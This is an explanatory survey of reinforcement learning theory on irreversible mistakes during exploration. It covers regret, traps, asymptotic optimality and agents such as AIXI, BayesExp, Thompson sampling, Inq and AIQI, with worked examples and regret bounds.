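# Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learners and unrecoverable mistakes during exploration

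## Learning by trial and error when some mistakes are permanent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a system, called an agent, can learn to act well by trial and error. The agent starts with no information about how its surroundings work. After each action it receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing, but it isn't given the right answers.

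Trial and error works well when mistakes can be undone. A program learning backgammon can lose any number of games, because each new game begins from the opening position. But a self-driving car cannot compensate for a crash by driving well later, as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They call such irreparable errors catastrophes, and observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes there are none. The assumption matters most for agents that explore thoroughly. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that, under a mild assumption, an agent that explores enough to become optimal in every computable environment will end up destroyed or incapacitated.

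### Agent, environment and value

At each time step, the agent sends an action to its environment, which returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are its motor movements and the data it sends over a network. Its observations are camera and sensor readings, and its reward may come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

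The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that takes the history and gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action. The environment is a rule that takes the history and the latest action and gives the probability of each observation and reward.

Most work in the field assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the latest observation, or "state", contains everything that bears on what happens next, so the agent can ignore earlier observations and actions. General environments need not have this property. Cohen and colleagues describe one that shows the agent nothing and gives a reward of 1 only when the agent's action is the word "prime" or "composite" and correctly describes the number of the current time step. No finite set of states captures this environment, though a short program could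 run it. It is computable, meaning that a program can calculate its probabilities to any precision.

Since rewards may keep coming forever, their plain sum can be infinite. Discounting solves this by giving the reward at step $k$ a weight $\gamma_k$, with weights that add up to a finite total. The usual choice is geometric, $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ for some number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after a history $h_{<t}$, is then

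$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\!\left[\,\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right], \qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

A policy's value is its expected discounted reward from now on, divided by the remaining discount weight. A policy that earns 1 at every future step has value 1, and one that earns nothing has value 0. Without the division, every policy's value would shrink to zero as the weights did, and any claim about long-run value would be trivially true. The optimal value, $V^*_{\nu}(h_{<t})$, is the highest that any policy can attain from the same history.

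Discounting also determines how far ahead an agent looks. Its effective horizon, for a tolerance of 1%, is the number of steps after which at most 1% of the remaining weight is left. This horizon is 44 steps with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 with $\gamma = 0.99$, regardless of the agent's age. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses the same notion and notes that ignoring everything beyond the horizon changes the value by at most the tolerance. If the agent instead weights step $k$ by $1/k^2$, its horizon grows roughly in proportion to its age.

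### Exploration when mistakes are cheap

The simplest learning problem is a row of slot machines, called a multi-armed bandit. Cohen and colleagues use one with two arms. The good arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, the bad arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/3, and otherwise the reward is 0. An agent that knew these probabilities would always pull the good arm, for an average reward of 2/3 per pull. Without that knowledge, it has to try both arms, and each pull of the bad arm earns 1/3 less on average. Pulling the arm that looks best is called exploitation, and pulling another arm to learn about it is called exploration.

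Too little exploration does lasting harm even here. Suppose the agent tries each arm once and from then on always pulls the arm with the higher average payout. With probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, the good arm pays nothing on its one trial and the bad arm pays 1. The good arm's average is then zero and the bad arm's average always stays above zero, so the agent pulls the bad arm forever.

This is easy to fix by having the agent pull a random arm with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. It then makes about 14 random pulls in the first million steps. The number of random pulls grows without limit, so the agent eventually overcomes bad luck, while the fraction of steps spent exploring approaches zero.

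An agent's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy starting from the same place. The agent stuck on the bad arm loses 1/3 per step, so its regret is linear, meaning it grows in proportion to time. If the loss per step goes to zero, regret is sublinear. Leike treats a class of problems as learnable when some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret on all of it, and bandits meet that condition. Even so, worst-case regret over $m$ pulls of $k$ arms is at least of the order of $\sqrt{km}$, which for two arms and a million pulls is about 1,400 units, up to a constant factor.

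A Bayesian agent approaches the bandit with a set of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions, and a prior, which gives each world-model a probability. After each step, it multiplies each world-model's probability by the probability that model assigned to what just happened, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the agent has two equally likely world-models, one in which the left arm is the good one and one in which the right arm is. If the left arm pays, the probability of "left is good" rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After three payouts in a row from the left arm, it is 8/9.

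A Bayes-optimal agent follows the policy with the highest value averaged over its world-models, weighted by their current probabilities. It therefore explores only while it expects the information to bring more reward than exploring gives up. Leike shows that if the true environment is among its world-models, the agent is sure to learn the value of the policy it follows, but it may stay wrong forever about actions it never takes.

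### Traps and ways of assuming them away

In a bandit problem, a player who pulls the wrong arm faces the same choice again on the next turn, but in other environments a mistake can be permanent. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example. The agent starts in a state where action *a* gives a reward of 1 every time. If it ever takes action *b*, it moves permanently to a state where every action gives 0. This state is a trap, which Kosoy defines by its effect on regret. Once the agent is in a trap, its regret grows at least linearly however well it acts. In another environment, *a* and *b* are swapped, and an agent that has tried neither action cannot tell which of the two environments it is in.

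Theorists have mostly dealt with traps by assuming that there are none. An environment is recoverable if the agent can undo every mistake. For MDPs this comes in several grades, which Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, list. In an ergodic MDP the agent can get from any state to any other under any policy; in a communicating MDP there is, for any two states, some policy that leads from one to the other. (Usage is loose. Cohen and colleagues say "ergodic" where a suitable policy is enough.)

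For general environments, Leike compares two agents. One follows the worst possible policy until time $t$ and then switches to the optimal one, while the other was optimal all along. The environment is recoverable if the gap between the values they can still achieve vanishes as $t$ grows. Under geometric discounting, eventual recovery is not enough, because recovery takes time and only a fixed stretch of time matters to the agent. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) points out that a recoverable environment must then allow faster and faster recovery as time goes on.

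The other device is the episodic reset. The environment periodically returns the agent to a starting position, as happens when a new game of backgammon begins, so a disaster ruins only one episode. Both devices suit games and simulators, but Kosoy objects that they do not suit an expensive spacecraft or surgery unless a simulator is accurate enough to train in.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

Without these assumptions, a short argument rules out any guarantee of low regret. It is based on an example Marcus Hutter gave in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which appears again as the "HeavenHell example" in his later *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*.

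An agent at a fork can go left or right. In World A, left leads to Heaven, where the reward is 1 at every step forever, and right leads to Hell, where it is always 0. In World B, the destinations are swapped. The agent has tried neither action, and everything it has observed so far is the same in both worlds. After its first move, nothing it does can change its reward.

Let the agent go left with probability $p$. Since it has the same information in both worlds, $p$ is the same in both. Count the rewards over $T$ steps, beginning with the one that follows the opening move:

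- In World A the agent expects $pT$. The best policy goes left and gets $T$, so regret is $(1-p)T$.
- In World B the agent expects $(1-p)T$. The best policy goes right and gets $T$, so regret is $pT$.

The two regrets add up to $T$ for every $p$, so at least one of them is $T/2$ or more. Every learner therefore loses at least half the attainable reward in one of the worlds. An agent that tosses a fair coin loses exactly half in each, while an agent that always goes left loses nothing in World A and everything in World B.

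Osband and Van Roy stress that the bound holds even for an agent that knows the entire structure of the problem except which action is right. Bayesian reasoning does not help either. If the prior gives World A a probability of 0.9, the agent goes left and expects to lose only a tenth of the reward, but if it is in World B it loses all of it. One step later it knows for certain which world it is in, when it can no longer use that knowledge. The two-armed bandit also had a pair of mirrored worlds, but it was learnable because the agent could still act on what it had found out.

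Heaven or Hell is an extreme example because it gives the agent no hint of danger, while real cliffs tend to be recognizable. The argument therefore rules out a guarantee that covers all environments, but it doesn't show that agents in practice cannot avoid traps. Kosoy concludes that an agent needs prior knowledge about its environment, which people can either write into the algorithm or supply while the agent is learning.

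### Measuring from the start or from the present position

Plaut and colleagues deliberately define regret by comparing the agent with a reference policy that starts from the same initial state and makes better choices. The two run separately, so if the agent is in Hell while the reference policy is in Heaven, the agent's regret is $T-1$ (their version does not count the first step).

A more forgiving standard compares the agent, at each moment, with the best policy available from its current state. In Hell the best attainable reward is 0 and the agent receives 0, so it has no shortfall, and the same is true in Heaven. Every agent in the Heaven or Hell problem therefore meets this standard from its second step onward, and the averaging argument does not apply. Cohen and colleagues remark drily that an agent in a trap is "(finally) acting optimally". Some of the episodic literature uses the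 same comparison even though the environment is never really reset. As Kosoy explains, it measures each episode against the best policy for that episode and takes all earlier behaviour as given, so an algorithm can enter a trap and still have sublinear regret by this measure.

The forgiving standard still rules out some agents, such as the bandit player stuck on the bad arm, who falls short of it at every step, forever. To meet it, an agent has to find out whatever is worth knowing from its current position, which is a fair description of learning. The Heaven or Hell example does not settle whether some agent could do this in every computable environment. Formal versions of the standard are called asymptotic optimality.

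The drawback appears once the agent has something to lose. In a modified version of the fork, one action is safe and always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other is to pull a lever that nobody has pulled before. The lever leads to Heaven in one possible world and to Hell in the other.

| Policy | Where the lever leads | Long-run loss per step, measured from the start | Long-run loss per step, measured from the present position |
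|---|---|---|---|
| Never pull the lever | Heaven | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Never pull the lever | Hell | 0 | 0 |
| Pull the lever | Heaven | 0 | 0 |
| Pull the lever | Hell | 1/2 | 0 |

The two policies do equally well when measured from the start, since each loses half a unit per step in one of the worlds. Pulling the lever never causes a long-run loss when measured from the present position, because an agent that lands in Hell is compared only with the best it can do from there. An agent that must meet this more forgiving standard in both worlds has to pull the lever. Leike concludes more generally that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, because any of them might contain hidden treasure.

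## 2000 to 2026: the search for an agent that becomes optimal in every environment

The obvious candidate for an agent that ends up acting optimally from wherever it stands, in every computable environment, was AIXI, which Hutter introduced in his 2000 report. AIXI is a Bayes-optimal agent whose world-models are all the computable environments at once, with a prior that favours simple ones. If $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment $\nu$, AIXI starts by giving $\nu$ a weight $w(\nu)$ proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore gets about a thousand times the weight of one that needs 20 bits. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each step and follows the policy

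$$\pi^*_{\xi} \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}).$$

No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it as an idealized model of a very capable agent. If the world is computable, the true environment is one of AIXI's world-models. Hutter conjectured that AIXI would therefore act optimally in the long run, at least on average over time, in every computable environment.

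Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, refuted the conjecture and extended the result to every agent of this type with a fixed prior. Lattimore and Hutter explain in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that the proof works because AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this surprising because people usually assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

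### How a rational agent comes to stop exploring

A small example from Cohen and colleagues shows that the two things are compatible. At every step, the agent can either take a guaranteed reward of 1/2 or press a button. The button gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on, or it gives 0 forever. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the button never working. It spreads the other half over the possible starting steps, with probability $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ for step $i$ (1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, 1/24 for step 2). The discount factor is 0.9.

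At step 0, an agent that never presses the button has a value of 0.5. If it presses once, there is a 1/4 chance that the button already works, in which case the agent can keep pressing and has a value of 1. Otherwise it loses one step's reward and goes back to collecting 1/2, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Pressing is therefore worth

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875,$$

which beats 0.5, so the agent explores.

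Now suppose it presses at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting date up to 100. The remaining dates had a combined prior probability of only 1/204, so after rescaling, "never works" has a probability of 102/103. Even if the agent assumes, generously, that the button pays off at once in all the remaining cases, another press is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103}\times 1 \approx 0.455,$$

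which is less than 0.5. The agent stops pressing. Nothing it observes afterwards will change its probabilities, because all of its remaining world-models agree that the other action pays 1/2. The calculation comes out the same way at every later step, so the agent never presses again.

After a failed press at step $n$, the probability that the button will ever work is $1/(n+3)$. Pressing cannot be worthwhile once this probability is below 1/11, so a failure at step 9 is enough to stop the agent from ever pressing again.

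If the button starts working at step 1,000, an agent that gave up on it at step 100 loses half a unit of reward at every step from then on, and so fails to meet even the weaker standard. Yet at every step the agent took the action with the highest expected value given its prior and its observations. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable because thorough exploration can lead an agent into mistakes it cannot recover from.

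### Priors that rule out exploration altogether

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed priors under which AIXI may never explore at all. For any computable policy $\pi$, however bad, their "dogmatic prior" puts most of its weight on a world-model that behaves as AIXI would ordinarily expect while it follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure from $\pi$. The rest of the weight goes to the ordinary mixture of all computable environments, so each of them still has positive probability.

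The parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the dogma. The threatening world-model has probability $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, so departing from $\pi$ is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that departing from $\pi$ leads to hell, and it follows $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than 1% of the maximum reward. While the agent follows $\pi$, experience cannot weaken the dogma, because the threatening world-model makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture.

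In a bandit problem, such a prior can keep AIXI on any arm that gives some reward, however small. In a bit-prediction task, it can keep AIXI on a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing. However, a Bayes-optimal agent in an ergodic MDP does become optimal if its horizon grows without limit, and the threat of hell has no effect on an agent that looks only one step ahead.

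Dogmatic priors are hard to rule out in principle because $K(\nu)$ depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and Leike and Hutter could find no neutral way to choose the language. Their paper also showed that Pareto optimality could not serve as a fallback criterion. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Every policy meets this standard, because for any policy there is a computable environment that rewards exactly its choices and punishes all others. Weak asymptotic optimality was the only criterion they reviewed that was achievable, non-trivial and independent of the prior.

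### The strong and weak definitions

Lattimore and Hutter had defined that form in 2011, together with a stronger one. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, for every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\Big[V^*_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\Big] = 0 .$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[V^*_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\Big] = 0 .$$

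In both formulas, $h_{<t}$ is the history that $\pi$ itself has produced in $\mu$. If the policy or the environment involves chance, the limit must hold with probability 1.

Weak asymptotic optimality permits infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the fraction of time the agent spends on them goes to zero. For example, suppose one arm of a bandit always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. An agent that pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is weakly optimal, because it pulls that arm only 20 times in the first million steps and the fraction keeps shrinking toward zero. It isn't strongly optimal, because with a discount factor of 0.9 its value is at least 0.1 below the optimum each time it is about to pull the bad arm.

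Both forms compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position, so neither penalizes it for having entered a trap. If the agent enters a trap at step 1,000 and every action there gives a reward of 0, the gap is zero from then on and the strong condition holds. The weak condition also holds, because the first thousand steps add at most $1000/n$ to the average, which vanishes as $n$ grows. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, note that an agent that destroys itself on its first step is also asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter saw the problem and thought learning algorithms could not avoid it wherever mistakes can be permanent.

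### What no agent can achieve

These definitions are lenient about traps but still hard to satisfy. Lattimore and Hutter considered only deterministic environments, and most of their results were negative. Their impossibility results concern deterministic policies.

"Asymptotically Optimal Agents" (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) showed that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments, for any computable discount function. The proof uses an environment in which going up gives a reward of 1/2 and going down gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent about to go down three times in a row has a value of at most about 0.36, while always going up has a value of 0.5. A strongly optimal agent can make such a run only finitely often, so it makes none after some step $T$. A second environment is identical except that, after $T$, going down gives a reward of 1 from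 the third consecutive down onward. The agent never makes that run, so it observes the same things and acts the same way in both environments. Its value in the second environment therefore never exceeds 1/2 after $T$, while going down persistently has a value of 0.81. In the general proof, the agent's value stays at least 1/4 below the optimal value.

The argument relies on the fact that a deterministic agent can become strongly optimal only if it stops making long explorations, after which the environment can change without the agent finding out.

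No computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. An environment can run a copy of the agent's program, predict its next action, and give a reward of 1 for any other action. The agent then gets 0 at every step instead of 1. Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a computable randomized policy could be weakly optimal, though they thought it unlikely. Cohen and colleagues note in their 2019 paper that no computable policy, even a randomized one, is strongly optimal. Lattimore and Hutter did not think their result for deterministic policies mattered much in practice, because the hostile environment has to be about as complex as the agent, and the world doesn't generally seem to be adversarial in this way.

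With discount weights of $1/(k(k+1))$, an agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, and no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal. To find out whether a course of action is rewarding in the long run, an agent of age $t$ may have to persist with it until age $2t$. The experiment then takes up half the agent's life, which is enough to affect the average. If the agent gives up experiments of this length, it can miss rewards that require such persistence.

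### Exploring in random bursts

For geometric discounting, where the horizon stays fixed, Lattimore and Hutter found a weakly optimal agent. It works through a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits everything it has seen. At each step $t$, it also starts exploring with probability $1/t$, taking random actions for about $\log t$ steps.

To see why this suffices, note that the agent never returns to an environment that an observation has contradicted, and never moves past the true one, so it eventually settles on one entry in the list. If the policy for this entry is not optimal on average, then for a non-negligible fraction of the time some short sequence of actions would prove the entry wrong. The probabilities $1/t$ add up to infinity even over this fraction of the steps, so infinitely many bursts begin at such moments. The bursts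 eventually become longer than the sequence, and each then has the same small chance of containing it. One of them therefore succeeds, and the agent drops the entry, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled there.

With natural logarithms, the agent spends only about 95 of its first million steps exploring. But the guarantee applies only in the limit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the horizon is 44 steps, and the exploration bursts become that long only after about $10^{19}$ steps.

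The method also relies on the environment being deterministic. When observations involve chance, one unexpected observation rarely rules out a world-model, so the agent cannot simply eliminate models as it did before.

### Why a timetable misses rare events

Exploring at a rate that depends only on time has another weakness. Cohen and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper that an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ may fail to learn about something that is visible only once every $2^t$ steps.

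Suppose that a certain action has an unusual effect at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and at no other time. The agent explores at step $2^n$ with probability $1/2^n$. The expected number of explorations at the steps that matter, over an infinite life, is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{16}+\dots = 1 .$$

The agent has a 29% chance of never exploring at any of these steps, and with probability 1 it explores at only finitely many of them. It still explores infinitely often at steps when there is nothing to find.

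Reducing the exploration rate more slowly does not solve the problem. At a rate of $1/\sqrt{t}$, the expected number of explorations rises from 1 to about 2.4, which is still finite. For any rate that goes to zero, one can choose steps so far apart that the expected number of explorations at those steps is finite, and the agent fails in an environment that uses them.

An agent that fails in this way can still be weakly optimal, since only 19 of the first million steps are affected. But it isn't strongly optimal if the untried action would have given noticeably more reward, because the agent's value is then too low each time the event recurs.

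### Exploring when there is something to learn

A natural remedy is to make exploration depend on how much the agent still has to learn. For a Bayesian agent, information gain measures this. If the agent's probabilities change from $w(\nu \mid h)$ to $w(\nu \mid h')$, the gain is

$$\mathrm{IG} = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h')\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu \mid h')}{w(\nu \mid h)} .$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the two-armed bandit of the previous section, with two equally likely world-models, the first pull changes the probability of "left is good" from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, a gain of 0.08 bits. After three payouts in a row, the probability is 8/9 and the agent can expect only 0.03 bits from the next pull. The agent can predict roughly how far its probabilities will move but not in which direction, because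 if it could predict the direction, it would already have adjusted them.

The information the agent expects to gain over its whole life is at most the entropy of its prior, which is 1 bit in this example. For the class of all computable environments, a slight change to AIXI's prior makes this entropy finite.

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore described in his 2013 doctoral thesis, makes use of this. It normally acts as a Bayes-optimal agent, but when the information it could expect to gain exceeds a threshold, it ignores reward for one effective horizon and follows the policy it expects to be most informative. The threshold falls over time, but exploration still becomes rarer because there is only a finite amount to learn. Whenever the agent is not exploring, it expects to learn little from any course of action within its horizon. Its predictions about all of them must therefore be nearly right,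 so it does nearly as well as possible by maximizing the reward it predicts.

BayesExp is weakly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, provided that its horizon grows more slowly than its age. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) added that combining a Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring one, as BayesExp does, gives the best possible worst-case bounds on how much experience the agent needs, for a very general class of environments. However, BayesExp seeks information without considering what it might lose by doing so. Leike and Hutter object that it has to take actions that its own world-models rate as very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

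### Thompson sampling

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* studies an agent that draws one world-model at random from a set, weighted by their current probabilities, and acts as though it were true for one effective horizon before drawing again. The agent never deliberately explores. William Thompson proposed this sampling method for bandits in 1933.

The true environment's probability never goes to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and following the policy that is actually best. The agent also draws false world-models that predict more reward from other policies. When it tries one of those policies and the predicted reward doesn't appear, the false model loses probability. Eventually, nearly all the probability is on world-models whose optimal policies are also nearly optimal in the true environment.

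The exploration is thus a by-product of the search for reward, so it is narrower than that of BayesExp, which investigates everything. It can still lose a lot of reward. Suppose a bandit has 101 arms. The first is known to give a reward of 0.99, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. A Bayes-optimal agent with a moderate horizon pulls the first arm every time and loses 1 unit of reward over 100 steps. Thompson sampling tries about 50 arms on average before it finds the best one, and loses about 50 units.

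The paper proves that the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero, however the horizon grows. In recoverable environments, the agent also has sublinear regret if the discount function is reasonably well-behaved. The paper leaves open whether the agent is also weakly optimal, since convergence in expectation and weak optimality don't imply each other. Cohen and colleagues later describe the agent as weakly optimal.

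Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, and the counterexample resembles the one with the three downs. The agent can stay where it is and receive a reward of 1/2 per step, or take two steps along a path that gives no reward unless it has been unlocked. The path never unlocks in the true environment, but in other world-models it unlocks after step 10, step 1,000, or any other step, and the agent cannot rule any of these out in advance. It therefore samples one from time to time and sets off along the path. After the first step, turning back is optimal and has a value of 0.45 if the discount factor is 0.9. But the agent follows its sampled world-model for a full horizon, so it takes the second step, and its value is at most 0.405. This happens less and less often but never stops, so the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value does not converge to zero.

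### Inq: exploration without commitment

In 2016 nobody knew whether a randomized policy could be strongly optimal. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 that it could. Their agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner or Inq, explores to gain information, as BayesExp does, but it decides at each step whether to keep exploring.

Inq considers "expeditions" of every length. The best $m$-step expedition is the plan for the next $m$ steps from which the agent expects the most information, $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$. At each step, the probability of taking the action that belongs to an $m$-step expedition begun $k$ steps ago is

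$$\rho(m,k)=\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant and $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the information the agent expected when the expedition began. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action.

To complete a ten-step expedition by this route, Inq has to draw it ten times in a row. Each draw has a probability of at most 1/1100, so the chance of completing the expedition is less than $10^{-30}$. This low probability makes strong optimality possible, because the value of a policy is an expectation over everything that may happen next, including the agent's own random choices. An agent that has taken the first step of a long detour but will almost certainly turn back has lost almost no value, while an agent committed to the whole detour has lost more. Deterministic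 policies are always committed in this sense, which is why Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof applies to them and not to Inq.

The proof that Inq is strongly optimal starts from the fact that Inq can gain only a finite amount of information. If the chance of starting an $m$-step expedition stayed above some fixed level, Inq would keep completing such expeditions and eventually gain more information than that. So this chance goes to zero for every $m$. Since the first term in the formula does not change with time, the expected information must go to zero. Inq then expects to learn almost nothing from even the most informative $m$-step plan, so it predicts the results of every $m$-step plan almost correctly. Its Bayes-optimal actions are therefore nearly optimal in the true environment, and it takes them nearly all the time.

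Exploration no longer misses rare events. Suppose something can happen only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, and Inq has not yet tried the relevant action at those steps. The information it expects to gain from trying is then as high at the thousandth opportunity as at the first, so its probability of trying stays up until it has learned what it can.

The argument requires a bounded horizon, as under geometric discounting. Inq's predictions become accurate for any fixed number of steps ahead, but they may not improve fast enough to cover a horizon that keeps growing. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. Inq is not computable for this class, though it is computable for many smaller classes.

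They also tested an approximate version in simulated grids containing one cell that paid a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. On 10 × 10 grids, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling did about equally well. On 20 × 20 grids, Thompson sampling did worse because it often sampled a world-model that placed the reward beyond the six steps it could plan ahead. It then moved at random, while the other two headed for cells they had not visited. The grids contained nothing that could harm an agent, so the experiment measured how well these agents explore in safe environments.

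### AIQI: learning without a world-model

AIXI, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all maintain world-models and plan with them. Most practical reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning the agent learns directly how much reward tends to follow each action. In February 2026, *A Model-Free Universal AI* by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee presented the first model-free agent proven optimal in general environments, called Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI).

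For each available action, AIQI predicts the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps, rounded down to one of $M$ levels. It does this by Bayesian inference over a class of "return-predictors", which take the history and an action and give a probability for each level. Then it takes the action with the highest predicted reward. AIQI doesn't learn whether a prediction was right until $H$ steps later, so it rotates among $N$ predictors. Each predictor is used once every $N$ steps, and by its next turn AIQI knows the results of all its earlier predictions.

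AIQI explores in the crudest way of all, picking an action uniformly at random with a fixed probability $\tau$ at every step. Events at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on pose no problem, because the agent has the same chance of exploring each time. In the long run it tries every action infinitely often in any recurring situation, and if one of those actions is fatal, it eventually takes it.

An agent that keeps acting at random cannot become fully optimal, so the guarantee allows for a tolerance. For every environment $\nu$ in the class, with probability 1,

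$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\Big[V^*_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\hat\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\Big]\le\varepsilon .$$

The gap may fluctuate forever, but in the long run it does not exceed $\varepsilon$ by any fixed amount. AIQI can achieve any positive $\varepsilon$ with suitable settings, whereas Lattimore and Hutter's argument rules out values below 1/4 for deterministic policies. The theorem requires an exploration rate of at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, AIQI can act at random once in a thousand steps. It then needs at least 1,000 reward levels, predictions that cover 66 steps, and 104 predictors.

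Like the theorems for the other agents, this one gives no rate of convergence. It also applies only when AIQI generates its own experience. If another policy chose the actions, AIQI would learn how much reward follows each action when that policy continues, so it could choose badly.

The main assumption is what game theorists call a grain of truth. A model-based agent needs the true environment to be among its world-models. AIQI needs the true return-predictor to be in its class, which is harder to arrange because future reward depends on AIQI's future actions, and those depend on its predictions. The class must therefore contain a correct description of an agent that uses that same class. An ordinary list of computable predictors might not contain one, since AIQI's policy need not be computable. Kim and Lee use a known theoretical device, the reflective oracle. This is a hypothetical machine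 that answers questions about the behaviour of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle, and it sometimes answers at random to avoid contradictions. If the environment and all the return-predictors may use the oracle, AIQI's policy can be computed with it too, and the true return-predictor belongs to the class. For the same reason, AIQI must be able to choose at random between actions it predicts are equally good.

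## 2010 to 2019: assuming recovery, knowing what is safe, or asking an advisor in finite environments

The theorems for Inq, AIQI and their predecessors give no rate of learning and don't count the reward lost to traps. Another line of work studies a much smaller class of environments, where researchers can bound the reward an agent has lost after any given number of steps. This work mostly measures regret from the start, so the loss from a trap counts in full. Each guarantee therefore depends on some reason why the agent will avoid traps.

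### Finite decision processes and their diameter

A finite Markov decision process has a fixed number $S$ of states and a fixed number $A$ of actions. Each state-action pair has its own fixed probabilities for the next state and the reward. An agent can therefore learn the whole environment by counting outcomes, provided it can keep returning to each state to try each action again.

How long it takes to come back is the subject of a parameter that Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced and named the diameter. For two states $s$ and $s'$, take the policy that gets from $s$ to $s'$ fastest, and let $T(s'\mid \pi, s)$ be the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs. The diameter is the expected travel time for the worst pair of states:

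$$D = \max_{s\neq s'}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[T(s'\mid \pi,s)\big].$$

In a row of ten rooms, where the agent can step left or right and every step succeeds, the diameter is 9. If the door out of the last room opens on one attempt in a thousand, the diameter rises to 1,008. If that door never opens from the inside, the last room can be a trap and the diameter is infinite. An MDP is communicating exactly when its diameter is finite.

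The algorithm that Jaksch and colleagues analysed, UCRL2, is an optimist. It keeps a set of all the MDPs that are statistically plausible given its counts, picks the one that promises the highest average reward, and follows the best policy for it. It recalculates whenever it has taken some action in some state as often during the current episode as in all earlier episodes together. (These episodes are only a schedule for recalculating, and nothing resets the agent.) With probability at least $1-\delta$, its regret after $T$ steps is at most

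$$34\, D S \sqrt{A\,T \log (T/\delta)} .$$

The bound is sublinear, since the loss per step shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, but its constants are large. For the ten rooms with ordinary doors and $\delta = 0.05$, it drops below $T$, the most any agent could lose, only after about 430 million steps. With the stiff door, this takes nearly 8 trillion steps, because the time needed grows with the square of the diameter. Once the door is permanently shut, the bound is infinite and gives no guarantee.

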